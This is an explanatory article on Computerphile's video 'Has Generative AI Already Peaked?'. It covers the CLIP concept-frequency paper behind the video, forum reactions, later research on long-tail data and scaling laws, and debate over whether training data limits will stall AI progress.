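# Computerphile's "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?" and the debate over diminishing returns

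## What did the video say, and who passed it on?

The YouTube channel Computerphile published the video "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?" on 9 May 2024. Generative AI models, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, produce new text, images or other media. In the video, the computer scientist Mike Pound discusses *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), a paper by Vishaal Udandarao and seven co-authors about how many examples of a thing an AI model needs before it can recognise or draw it. The researchers found diminishing returns, with each equal gain in performance on a concept taking several times as much data as the gain before. Whether generative AI is therefore about to stop improving is a separate question, and viewers began arguing about it as soon as they saw the title.

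Computerphile is the computer science sister channel of Numberphile, the mathematics channel run by filmmaker Brady Haran. Sean Riley filmed and edited this video, according to its description. Pound is an associate professor at the University of Nottingham. His staff page, *Michael Pound*, gives his field as computer vision, with much of the work on biological images, and mentions his regular appearances on Computerphile. The paper's subject, models that connect images with text, was close to his own research.

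Computerphile had already introduced CLIP, the model at the centre of that paper, in "How AI 'Understands' Images (CLIP)", which TheTVDB's episode list dates to 25 April, two weeks before this video. The argument is hard to follow without that background.

### How CLIP connects pictures with words

The first and largest stage of training a large AI model is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large collection of text or captioned images. Developers then adapt it to a particular job.

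CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a picture and a piece of text go together, but generates nothing itself. Until then, as DadOps' *CLIP from Scratch* describes, anyone who wanted a program to recognise dogs needed thousands of photographs labelled "dog", and then had to start again for cats. OpenAI used captions instead of labels, training CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them.

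Ontario Tech University's course notes, *CLIP* (2026), describe the two halves of the model. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the version Explainer Library describes). A text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Because the lengths match, pictures and captions can be represented as points in one shared space, and the distance between them becomes meaningful as the model trains.

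Training works on a batch of N pictures with their N captions. It computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture i and every caption j, and then adjusts both encoders to shrink the following quantity for each picture:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the share of the total score, across all N captions, that goes to the picture's own caption. Training raises that share by pulling the picture towards its own caption and pushing it away from the other N − 1. A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. The constant τ, the "temperature", controls how much small differences in similarity count. In the finished model it is about 0.01, so a caption with a similarity of 0.30 gets a share e³ times, or roughly 20 times, as large as one with 0.27.

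CLIP can then classify images with almost no extra work. Suppose someone wants to sort photographs into cats, dogs and otters, which CLIP wasn't specifically trained to do. They write a caption for each animal, such as "a photo of a cat", run the captions through the text encoder, and give each photograph the label whose vector is closest to the photograph's own. They can add another animal by writing another caption. Researchers use the term "zero-shot performance" for how well a model does on a task without task-specific training examples.

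"Zero" can mislead there. Nobody gave CLIP a training set for the otter task, but its 400 million pairs may well include thousands of otters with the word "otter" in the caption. Explainer Library credits the model's success on unfamiliar sets of labels to the scale and diversity of those pairs. Udandarao and colleagues examined how much of that success is generalisation and how much is exposure by comparing performance on each concept with the number of times the concept appears in the pretraining data.

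CLIP matters to generative AI because image generators use parts of it. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, as DadOps notes, is a frozen CLIP model, meaning that the developers left it unchanged while they trained the rest of the system. The encoder converts the user's prompt into vectors, which guide the generator as it turns random noise into a picture. If the encoder represents a rare plant poorly, those vectors guide the generator poorly. The argument applies to text-only chatbots only by analogy, because they have no such direct connection with CLIP. Like CLIP, language models learn from huge web collections in which a few subjects are very common and most are scarce.

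### From a curve to a question

Computerphile summarizes the video in one sentence, saying that a new paper suggests "diminishing returns from larger and larger generative AI models". This is milder than the title, since returns can diminish for a very long time without reaching zero. It also differs slightly from the paper, whose abstract is about the amount of data, not the size of the model. A user called barsoap, who started a discussion of the video on Lemmy, a network of linked forums, pointed this out to a commenter who thought the limit concerned parameter counts.

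The hope behind ever larger pretraining runs is that a model given enough varied examples will start to handle things that barely appear in its training data. On a graph of performance against data, the line would keep climbing steeply or even bend upwards. In another Lemmy thread, where dick_stitches has the top comment, flora_explora recalls an "exciting curve" of this kind from the video but considers it out of reach, arguing that a generative model cannot outperform its own data and will stagnate.

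The shape that Udandarao and colleagues reported is a log-linear trend. If n is the number of examples of a concept, performance follows

$$P = a + b \log_{10} n$$

so that multiplying the examples by ten always adds the same amount, b. Take b to be 10 percentage points, purely for illustration. If 1,000 examples give 40% accuracy, then 50% takes 10,000 examples, 60% takes 100,000 and 70% takes a million. The user magic_lobster_party, in barsoap's thread, took the practical lesson from the video to be about cost: at some point more data will be too expensive for the accuracy it buys.

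Such a curve is worst for rare things. The web has far more pictures of cats than of any one species of tree, so a bigger crawl adds a great many cats and only a few pictures of the tree. Researchers call the many concepts that each appear rarely the long tail. flora_explora connected this part of the video with personal experience of image generators, which tend to produce something more common when asked for something obscure. Anyone who used one in 2024 will probably recognise the complaint, but it is an anecdote, and such failures can have causes other than a shortage of examples.

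According to Sonori, a viewer who commented in dick_stitches's thread, the paper's evidence was about image classifiers, and Pound explained how the same effect may apply to any neural network that uses modern transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and today's other language models. Another viewer in the thread, h3ndrik, reported that Pound said the result does not rule out growth in AI. h3ndrik took the result as a hint that progress with the methods of the time would probably stagnate. On these accounts, Pound was much more careful than the video's title, and presented the step from CLIP to generative AI in general as a possibility worth taking seriously.

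### Who shared it, and what they heard

People shared the video under its own title. The blog post New Savanna's *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?* (2024) appeared on the same day and reproduced the paper's abstract in full without commentary, so the heading asked a broader question than the abstract answered. On Lemmy, sexy_peach posted the link to one technology community in *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?*, and it was also posted in two others. The video was also shared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members often argue about where AI is heading. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended it as an overview for people confused by the paper's title.

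Some viewers agreed that generative AI had peaked. Lvxferre, in barsoap's thread, held that the current generation of models had peaked for the reasons in the video. They would remain useful but were a dead end for progress, and a breakthrough would have to come from a different architecture. CheesyFox dated the peak to 2022 because silicon chips were close to their limits. That is an argument about hardware, and a curve about training data does not support it. Murvel went furthest, claiming that diminishing returns would set in well before general intelligence *no matter* the technique. When boyi asked for proof, Murvel said that the researchers had only calculated what happens as the training set grows. Womble said, more accurately, that current techniques yield logarithmic returns on data and that the argument did not rule out other techniques.

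The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar leap, qualified with "if I'm interpreting it right". The commenter took the paper to mean that the kind of data and computing power OpenAI was adding to GPT would bring diminishing returns, and that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking) was unlikely without big algorithmic advances. But GPT is a language model, and the abstract the commenter was summarising names CLIP and Stable Diffusion and includes no measurements of GPT.

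Other people accepted the curve but denied that it settled much. In barsoap's thread, bamboo called it naive to infer from one boundary that the whole technology had peaked, and listed other ways forward, including small models that match large ones, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and setups where two models debate a subject. barsoap still thought that AI could get there eventually, but not by refining current designs, because they can learn but cannot develop their own learning strategies. One commenter on LessWrong found the slowdown plausible but expected it to matter little, since software around a model could have it check its own work and make several attempts. Another objected that the finding might hold only for CLIP, and that Computerphile had not mentioned CLIP's well-known flaws.

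In dick_stitches's thread, jarfil proposed gathering orders of magnitude more data by connecting a model to a robot in the real world. jarfil had said that the returns would diminish but the results would still improve. anachronist replied that massive increases in training data were exactly what had shown diminishing returns. Both were right about the log-linear curve. In the illustration above, each tenfold increase in data adds 10 points of accuracy, so a thousandfold increase would add 30 points, a large gain that requires an enormous amount of data.

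darkphotonstudio called the video's title "a bit click-baity", since the paper dealt with one specific approach and not with AI in general. In the other thread, chrash0 found the video a bit sensational by Computerphile's standards. Sonori defended the title as accurate enough for a general audience, but suggested that a question about the fundamental limits of modern neural networks would have been more correct. dick_stitches, who said they hadn't watched the video, predicted that in 30 years the headline would look like old articles that dismissed the internet as a fad.

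In the thread that sexy_peach started, wewbull defended the word "peaked" by applying it to the rate of development rather than to performance. The distinction is sensible, but the paper's curve supports it less than it seems to. On a logarithmic curve, each extra example adds less than the one before, so in that sense the rate peaks with the first few examples of anything. Progress per year, however, also depends on how fast the data grows. If developers multiply their data by the same factor every year, the curve yields the same gain every year. The curve contains no dates, so it can't show that the rate peaked in 2024 without information about how fast the data was growing.

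The comments come from a few dozen people, nearly all using pseudonyms, on forums that attract people who already have opinions about AI. They show ways the video could be interpreted, but not how common each interpretation was among its viewers.

On 17 May, eight days after the video came out, the television channel France 24 ran an item titled "Have we reached peak generative AI?". It aired at the end of a week in which OpenAI and Google had announced more human-like assistants. The University of Nottingham's notice about the broadcast, *Have we reached peak generative AI*, lists Pound among those asking whether the technology would keep getting smarter "given its exponential hunger for data". The notice does not mention CLIP or the paper.

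## What did the paper measure, and what did it find?

Udandarao and colleagues released *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* in April 2024, a month before the video, and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. To separate generalisation from exposure, they needed to know how many examples of each concept the pretraining data held and how well a model performed on that concept.

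### Counting the concepts

Performance was easier to measure because researchers already had many tests for these models. Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 of those tests. In classification tests, the concepts are the labels, such as a breed of dog or a type of Boeing aircraft. In image generation and retrieval tests (retrieval means finding the picture that belongs to a caption, or the reverse), they are the nouns in the prompts and captions.

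To count examples, the team searched captions and pictures separately. They indexed the words in the captions by dictionary form, so "dogs" counts towards "dog". For the pictures, they used RAM++, a tagging model that estimates the probability that an image contains a given thing. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and accepted a tag only if its probability was above 0.7, because lower thresholds let in too many wrong tags.

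An image-caption pair counted toward a concept only when the concept appeared in both the image and the caption. A photograph of an otter captioned "a day at the river" would not count toward otters, and neither would a photograph of an empty riverbank captioned "looking for otters". This method misses many real examples, but few of the ones it counts are wrong.

The team did this for five datasets. Four were used to train CLIP models. The largest, LAION-400M, is a public collection of about 400 million pairs modeled on OpenAI's private one, and tagging its images took 2,070 hours on a single machine. The other three, CC-3M, CC-12M and YFCC-15M, have about 3, 12 and 15 million pairs. The team compared the counts in these four datasets with the performance of 10 CLIP models, and the counts in the fifth, LAION-Aesthetics, with the performance of 24 image generators.

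### The curve

For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept followed the log-linear trend, rising by a fixed amount, $b$, with each tenfold increase in the number of examples of it. Gaining $g$ points of accuracy therefore takes $10^{g/b}$ times as many examples, which is why the paper's title includes the word "exponential". If $b$ is 6 points instead of the illustrative 10, a gain of 30 points takes 100,000 times as many examples instead of 1,000.

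Both values are realistic. The paper's appendix gives average accuracy, in per cent, for concepts with similar counts. These are four of the ten models:

| Dataset and image encoder | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
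| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 (larger) | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Each tenfold increase in examples goes with about 10 more points in the first two rows and about 6 in the last two. On concepts with at most ten counted examples, the CC-12M model scored 26%, while the LAION-400M model with the same encoder scored 52%. So a concept's own count is clearly not all that matters. For example, a model may learn something about a rare bird from pictures of other birds.

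However, the LAION-400M model with the ViT-B/16 encoder also scored 52% on concepts with a count of zero. Some of that may be real generalisation, and some surely comes from examples in the data that the strict counting missed. Udandarao and colleagues left the zero counts out of their main plots because of this noise, and found that the trend held when they included them.

Every number in the table, like every point in the paper's classification plots, is an average over a bin of concepts. Averaging makes the trend easy to see but hides how much concepts in the same bin differ. They differ most among very common concepts, where the curves for CC-3M and CC-12M dip. The researchers suggest that this happens because some common words have several meanings ("watch", "bear", "fly") and others are so broad that their pictures vary widely, such as "dog" compared with the name of a breed.

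Later work on video gives an idea of how widely scores scatter when concepts aren't grouped into bins. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, tested a model that matches text with first-person cooking videos. They counted how often each action, such as "cut onion", appeared in its pretraining data. Scores rose with the logarithm of the count here too, but the strongest correlation across individual actions was 0.43. Counts of the verb, the noun and the pair together explained between 2.5% and 20% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. If image models are similar, frequency predicts performance on rare concepts as a group much better than performance on any one of them.

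The evidence on image generators, the part of the paper closest to the video's title, is weaker. Most of the concepts in those tests were common, so there was less of a trend to see, and existing human ratings of the pictures did not follow it consistently. The team therefore ran a small study. They used Stable Diffusion to generate headshots of 360 public figures, some named far more often than others in the training captions. Six volunteers compared the results with real photographs and judged whether each picture showed the right person. The scores rose log-linearly with the number of mentions. But the study used only six judges, one 2022-era model and pictures of faces, so it is weak evidence about image generators in general.

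### Checking for other explanations

Concepts that appear often in the training data are also more likely to have near-copies of the test images there. To check whether this explained the trend, the team tested a CLIP model trained without such images. Its developers had started with LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and removed the 50 million images most similar to those in ImageNet, the standard test of image classification. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained.

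The other main check used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts from the web's. Models trained on it showed the same relation. Models trained with SLIP and CyCLIP, two methods meant to make CLIP generalise better, also showed it. The relation held with different prompt wordings and when captions and images were counted separately.

None of these checks changed how often a model saw one concept while holding everything else constant. Things that are rare on the web are often also hard to recognise, so part of the slope may reflect difficulty. Telling a Cassin's finch from other finches, for example, would be harder than spotting a pizza even with equal numbers of photographs. The researchers also had no theory of why the relation should be logarithmic, and they left open how a model's size affects the slope.

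### The long tail

More than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared, relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare across datasets. The correlation between concept counts ranged from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M), even though the datasets differ greatly in size and filtering. All of them come from the web, so a bigger crawl will probably have the same gaps.

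Many pairs are also of little use for training a model. The caption and image shared no concept in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M. The researchers checked 200 random pairs from each dataset by hand and got similar figures, 7% and 40.5%. YFCC-15M comes from the photo site Flickr, where people tend to describe the occasion rather than what is in the picture.

To test models directly on rare concepts, the team built "Let It Wag!", a set of 130,000 images of 290 such concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They collected the images from Flickr and two search engines, kept only those from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. They then tested 40 CLIP models on the set.

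All 40 models did worse than on ImageNet. The paper's text reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, but its full results include larger ones. OpenAI's CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder fell from 68.3% to 37.9%, and the largest drop was almost 37 points. Stable Diffusion image generators also drew the wrong thing when asked for a chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal American bird, and seemed unable to depict an ocarina.

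However, the gap between ImageNet and "Let It Wag!" scores narrowed among the higher-capacity models, which gained about 1.58 points on "Let It Wag!" for each extra point on ImageNet. The models trained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion pairs, show this well because they share their data. The smallest scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on the rare concepts. The largest, with about 17 times as many parameters, scored 80.1% and 63.5%. That improvement of almost 22 points on rare concepts, with no new pictures, counts against reading the paper as proof that only more data can help. The gap would have to narrow eventually as ImageNet scores approached 100%, but the largest model was still about 20 points short of that.

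### New combinations of familiar things

The paper treats each concept separately, but much of what people want from these models involves combinations of concepts, such as an astronaut on a horse. No dataset can contain every combination. If CLIP can handle new combinations of concepts from its training data, it needs examples only of the individual concepts. Udandarao and colleagues described this ability as an open question, and two papers addressed it in 2025.

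Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reused the original counting method in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They took two standard sets of captioned photographs and selected the photographs whose objects had each appeared in a model's pretraining data but never all together. CLIP did about as well on these as on familiar combinations when searching for a picture from its caption, and slightly worse when searching for a caption from its picture.

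CLIP's success on a scene depended on how many examples there were of each object in it. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised these counts with the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. If one object has a million examples and the other has 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. The geometric mean predicted CLIP's success well, so one rare object can make CLIP fail on an otherwise easy scene.

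Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, came to a gloomier conclusion. They wanted to separate rare pairs from rare words, so they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

A broom and a spaniel may both be common and still have a low PMI. Qu and Xie used an image generator to make pictures of 200,000 pairs, each with one object from ImageNet and one other thing, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the ImageNet object. Accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with the average PMI of the words in the picture's caption. Accuracy was 18 points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest.

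The 0.99 correlation can only be for averages over groups of pictures, much like the bins in the original paper, because CLIP either names the object in a single picture correctly or doesn't. When Qu and Xie pasted small images of unrelated objects into real photographs, the correlation was 0.75. Bigger models helped only a little. The gap on the main pair of objects was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest. The effect also carried over to LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to answer questions about pictures.

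The apparent conflict between the two results may come from their different tests. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right item was among the first ten results, and the other objects in a scene help the model find it. Qu and Xie required the exact name of one object, with a second object as a distraction. A model could easily know both objects well enough to pass the first test and still fail the second.

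The results for video look worse. When Guo and Wray's model searched for a clip from its description, it scored 24.3 out of 100 on actions from its pretraining data. On new combinations of familiar verbs and nouns it scored 14.9, no better than the 15.0 it got when the verb or the noun was new. Extra examples of an action helped the model tell "cut onion" from "cut tomato", but did not help it tell "cut onion" from "wash onion".

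### More data, or the same data in other proportions

For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as in the largest sets reported before. They trained models on all of the pairs or on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so one trained on the 10 billion sample went through it ten times. The comparison therefore shows how much new pairs help compared with repeating old ones.

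Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion examples barely improved results on standard tests, which mostly show things familiar in Western countries. The largest model's error on ImageNet fell from 25.6% to 24.9%, and the difference across all the standard tests was not statistically significant (p = 0.9). The improvement on tests of cultural diversity was significant (p = 0.002). In one of these, the model has to identify where in the world a photograph of a household item comes from, and accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Results also improved more for languages that are scarce on the web, such as Telugu, than for common ones.

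This is roughly what one would expect from the long tail. Ten billion pairs already include as many dog pictures as a model of this size can use, but too few Telugu captions. Wang and colleagues also built their image encoders into PaliGemma, a model that writes text about pictures, and found that the additional data did not consistently improve its results.

A more efficient option is to show the model rare things more often. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted training images into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures, ranging from fewer than 1,000 images to over a million. They drew from each cluster in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2, so a cluster 1,000 times as large as another supplies only about four times as many examples. Pictures from the small clusters are repeated,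 while each round of training uses a different selection from the large ones.

With LAION-400M, this raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 31.9% under random sampling to 42.1%, with 8% more computing time. On a second dataset, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 46.5%. At the slope in the LAION-400M rows of the table above, a 10-point gain would take nearly 50 times as many examples of each concept, but Liang and colleagues achieved it without collecting more examples. Their experiment is also better evidence that exposure matters than the original counts were, because they changed the exposure themselves and accuracy rose.

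*Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original paper, moves in the same direction. It describes a method for choosing each batch of training data by the concepts in it, and reports strong results on long-tailed tests.

So far the main benefit is that training takes less compute. The best model from Liang and colleagues reached 52.0% on "Let It Wag!", while OpenAI's CLIP reached 37.9% with the same type of encoder. The Liang model used about 3% as much training compute as CLIP. But the 2024 paper had already listed a model with that type of encoder at 56.6%, and a much larger one at 71.9%.

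## Does the finding show that generative AI is near its limit?

In April 2024, a month before the video came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the paper in a blog post titled *Breaking news: Scaling will never get us to AGI*. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks have trouble generalising beyond the space around their training examples, and he took the new result as support. "Sooner or later, the exponential greed for data will exceed what is available," he wrote, drawing the sweeping conclusion that AGI will need a different approach.

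The full argument from the paper to a general limit goes roughly like this:

1. A model's performance on a concept rises only with the logarithm of the number of examples.
2. This is true of generative AI in general, not just of CLIP.
3. Training data cannot keep growing exponentially.
4. Nothing else can replace the missing data.
5. Therefore, progress will level off.

Marcus's own conclusion is about AGI, which is a different matter, since a technology can keep improving for decades without getting there.

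The meaning of "peaked" also matters. Diminishing returns mean only that gains get smaller, while a plateau means they have stopped or nearly stopped. A peak is literally followed by a decline, and the argument gives no reason to expect one. If a developer's new model is worse, the developer can keep using the old one.

The logarithmic curve alone implies diminishing returns but not a plateau, because a logarithm never stops rising. Whether performance plateaus depends on how the data grows. Suppose again that a tenfold increase in data adds 10 points. If developers double their data every year, performance rises by 3 points every year. If they add the same amount of data each year instead, performance rises by 3 points between the first year and the second, but by only 0.4 between the tenth and the eleventh. If they run out of data and find no substitute, performance stops rising. The prediction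 of a plateau therefore depends on all four premises.

### From many concepts to one growing dataset

Udandarao and colleagues compared common concepts with rare ones within the same trained model. They did not follow one model as its dataset grew, which a forecast of progress requires.

The comparison predicts the effect of a larger dataset only if three conditions hold. Rarity itself has to cause the low scores, and the rebalancing experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that it does, at least in part. The larger dataset has to contain proportionally more of everything, which is roughly true of web crawls. And 100 examples of a bird have to help the model as much in a large dataset as in a small one.

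In the paper's own figures, the accuracy curve across concepts in CC-12M seems to badly underestimate the gain from moving to the larger LAION-400M dataset. On concepts with at most ten examples in CC-12M, the model with the ViT-B/16 encoder scored about 26%. LAION-400M is about 33 times as large, so it should have between 33 and 330 examples of each. On the CC-12M curve, that many examples corresponds to an accuracy of about 39%. But the LAION-400M model with the same encoder scored between 57% and 61% on concepts with similar counts. This comparison is rough because the groups contain different concepts and the larger dataset probably came with a longer training run.

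It can also overestimate, as the experiment by Wang and colleagues shows: ten times as much data barely improved their results on ImageNet.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes one way to connect the two kinds of curve. Suppose a model has to learn many separate things whose frequencies follow a power law, so a few are common and most are rare. It learns the common ones first. More data lets it learn rarer ones, but these come up less often in tests, so learning them improves the average by less. The total error falls smoothly with diminishing returns, even if the model learns each thing all at once. On this account, the slope depends on the mix of the data as well as the amount.

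### CLIP, image generators and language models

The LessWrong commenter who thought the finding might hold only for CLIP attributed CLIP's flaws to its contrastive training, which rewards it only for matching pictures with the right captions. CLIP can therefore ignore any detail that doesn't help it match them. A model that draws pictures or writes text has to get such details right, so it might learn more from each example.

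Udandarao and colleagues also tested 24 image generators, but their main results for these use an automatic estimate of how attractive a picture is, which is a poor guide to whether it shows a wormsnake. And more than half of the generators are versions of Stable Diffusion, which depends on a CLIP text encoder, so CLIP's flaws could affect them too.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues had found similar effects in language models two years earlier. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. That is roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase, about the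 same as for the CLIP models trained on the smaller datasets.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people who could see the relevant text did best on those questions. The team then removed all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the dataset, and trained a smaller model from scratch. This model did much worse on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents had caused the higher accuracy on those questions.

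The effect extends beyond trivia to arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. After two worked examples, its multiplication accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in its training data.

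However, the gap was only 17 points for addition, where GPT-J performed much better overall. The gap almost disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which it did nearly perfectly after eight examples. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that this task is easy because it only requires putting a zero on the end. If they are right, frequency matters much less once a model has found a rule.

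These were small models by later standards, but *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was also less accurate on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. So there is good evidence that language models need many examples to remember a fact. There is far less evidence that every skill works this way, and Kandpal and colleagues left that question open. Writing a program, for instance, requires rules as well as facts.

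### What the scaling laws already implied

One reader of Marcus's post asked what was new in the paper, since scaling laws had already implied diminishing returns. These laws are empirical formulas that predict a model's error from its size or the amount of data or computing power used to train it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured error as "loss", meaning how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). When data was the limiting factor, the loss L depended on the number of training tokens D:

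$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Here $D_c$ is a constant. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.095}$, or about 1,500, times as much data. A tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by only about 20%.

So the reader had a point, because anyone who had worked through the 2020 formula knew that returns diminished steeply. Udandarao and colleagues added detail. A scaling law gives one average for a whole dataset, whereas their counts show which concepts a model has hardly begun to learn.

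Kaplan's co-authors included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became one of the best-known advocates of scaling. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined why anyone would be encouraged by such numbers. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power, an even worse return than for data. Ord describes this as "poor but predictable scaling". But the early training runs were cheap, so a rich company could afford to make them thousands of times larger, and a model slightly better at predicting text might be worth far more money.

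Ord cites estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed to about a third each year. Together, these are equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute, which would reach a millionfold in about five and a half years, compared with ten years from extra compute alone. Progress per year can therefore be fast even when returns per dollar are poor. This pace can't continue indefinitely, though. Ord told 80,000 Hours that one more halving would take another millionfold increase, and that for the one after that "probably it's game over".

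Scaling laws also allow for a plateau, since some of any text is unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in the range they tested, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a common version of the formula with an explicit floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C stands for data, model size or computing power, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however much of it a developer adds. A plateau at that floor might not be very disappointing. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Will scaling work?* (2023) that a model that reached that loss would be able to automate most intellectual work.

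*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually hold the architecture and training data constant when they measure a scaling law. A new method can therefore produce a better curve, but how much better is uncertain. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict with more context, and how quickly the connection between words weakens with distance. If that is right, a better architecture might lower the whole curve without making it steeper. That gives Marcus some support, but the derivation also suggests that different training text could change the slope.

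### How long can the inputs keep growing?

The inputs did grow exponentially for years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over six years, that compounds to a more than 15,000-fold increase.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading laboratories have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production, and speeding up production would be hard when the industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year.

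Text is a tighter limit, because people write only so much of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for some repetition during training, though the true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projected that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

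Forecasts like this have a poor record. In 2022 the group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It changed the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, and that a model could go through the same text several times without losing much quality. Each finding made the effective stock of text several times larger.

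Even so, the stock looks small when judged by Kaplan's formula. The largest dataset in the 2020 experiments had 23 billion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion in 2024. According to the formula, that 650-fold increase should nearly halve the loss. Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion would lower it by only another quarter. These figures are rough, because the formula comes from much smaller models and omits the floor, but they suggest that human-written text alone is unlikely to sustain the old pace.

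Developers could also make their models larger without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could be equivalent to increasing computing power up to a hundredfold, after which performance would level off. The claim that data can't keep growing exponentially is probably the safest of the four premises, if it refers only to text written by people.

### What could take the place of more examples?

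For facts, the simplest substitute is to let the model look them up. Kandpal and colleagues gave language models each question along with three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a standard search method. Accuracy improved most on rare facts, and the models no longer did especially badly on them. Making models larger was a much worse solution on its own. If the trend in the BLOOM models held, matching human accuracy on rare facts would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has.

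Selecting training data more carefully also helps, as Liang and colleagues showed, but it can only make better use of existing data. The larger hope is that models can produce their own training data.

In December 2023, before the paper or the video came out, the podcast host Patel set out both sides of this question in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than was available, so a few doublings in efficiency would hardly matter. Skeptic adds that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can increase its underlying abilities, and that confident researchers at AI companies have money at stake.

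Believer replies that most of the web is junk, so its inefficiency as training material proves little. Once a model gets a hard problem right in one attempt out of 100, developers can reward that attempt and train on it. The success rate might then rise to 10 in 100, then 90, and the model can move on to harder problems. For this to work, the model only has to be better at judging its own answers than at producing them.

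Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that Skeptic was right. He agreed with Skeptic that models would be in deep trouble if synthetic data and self-play failed. So he accepted most of the argument for a plateau and rejected only the claim that nothing could replace the missing data.

Leopold Aschenbrenner took much the same position in June 2024, a month after the video. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial interest in the answer. In the "data wall" section of *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series, he conceded that without something new, "we'd plateau" despite the massive investments.

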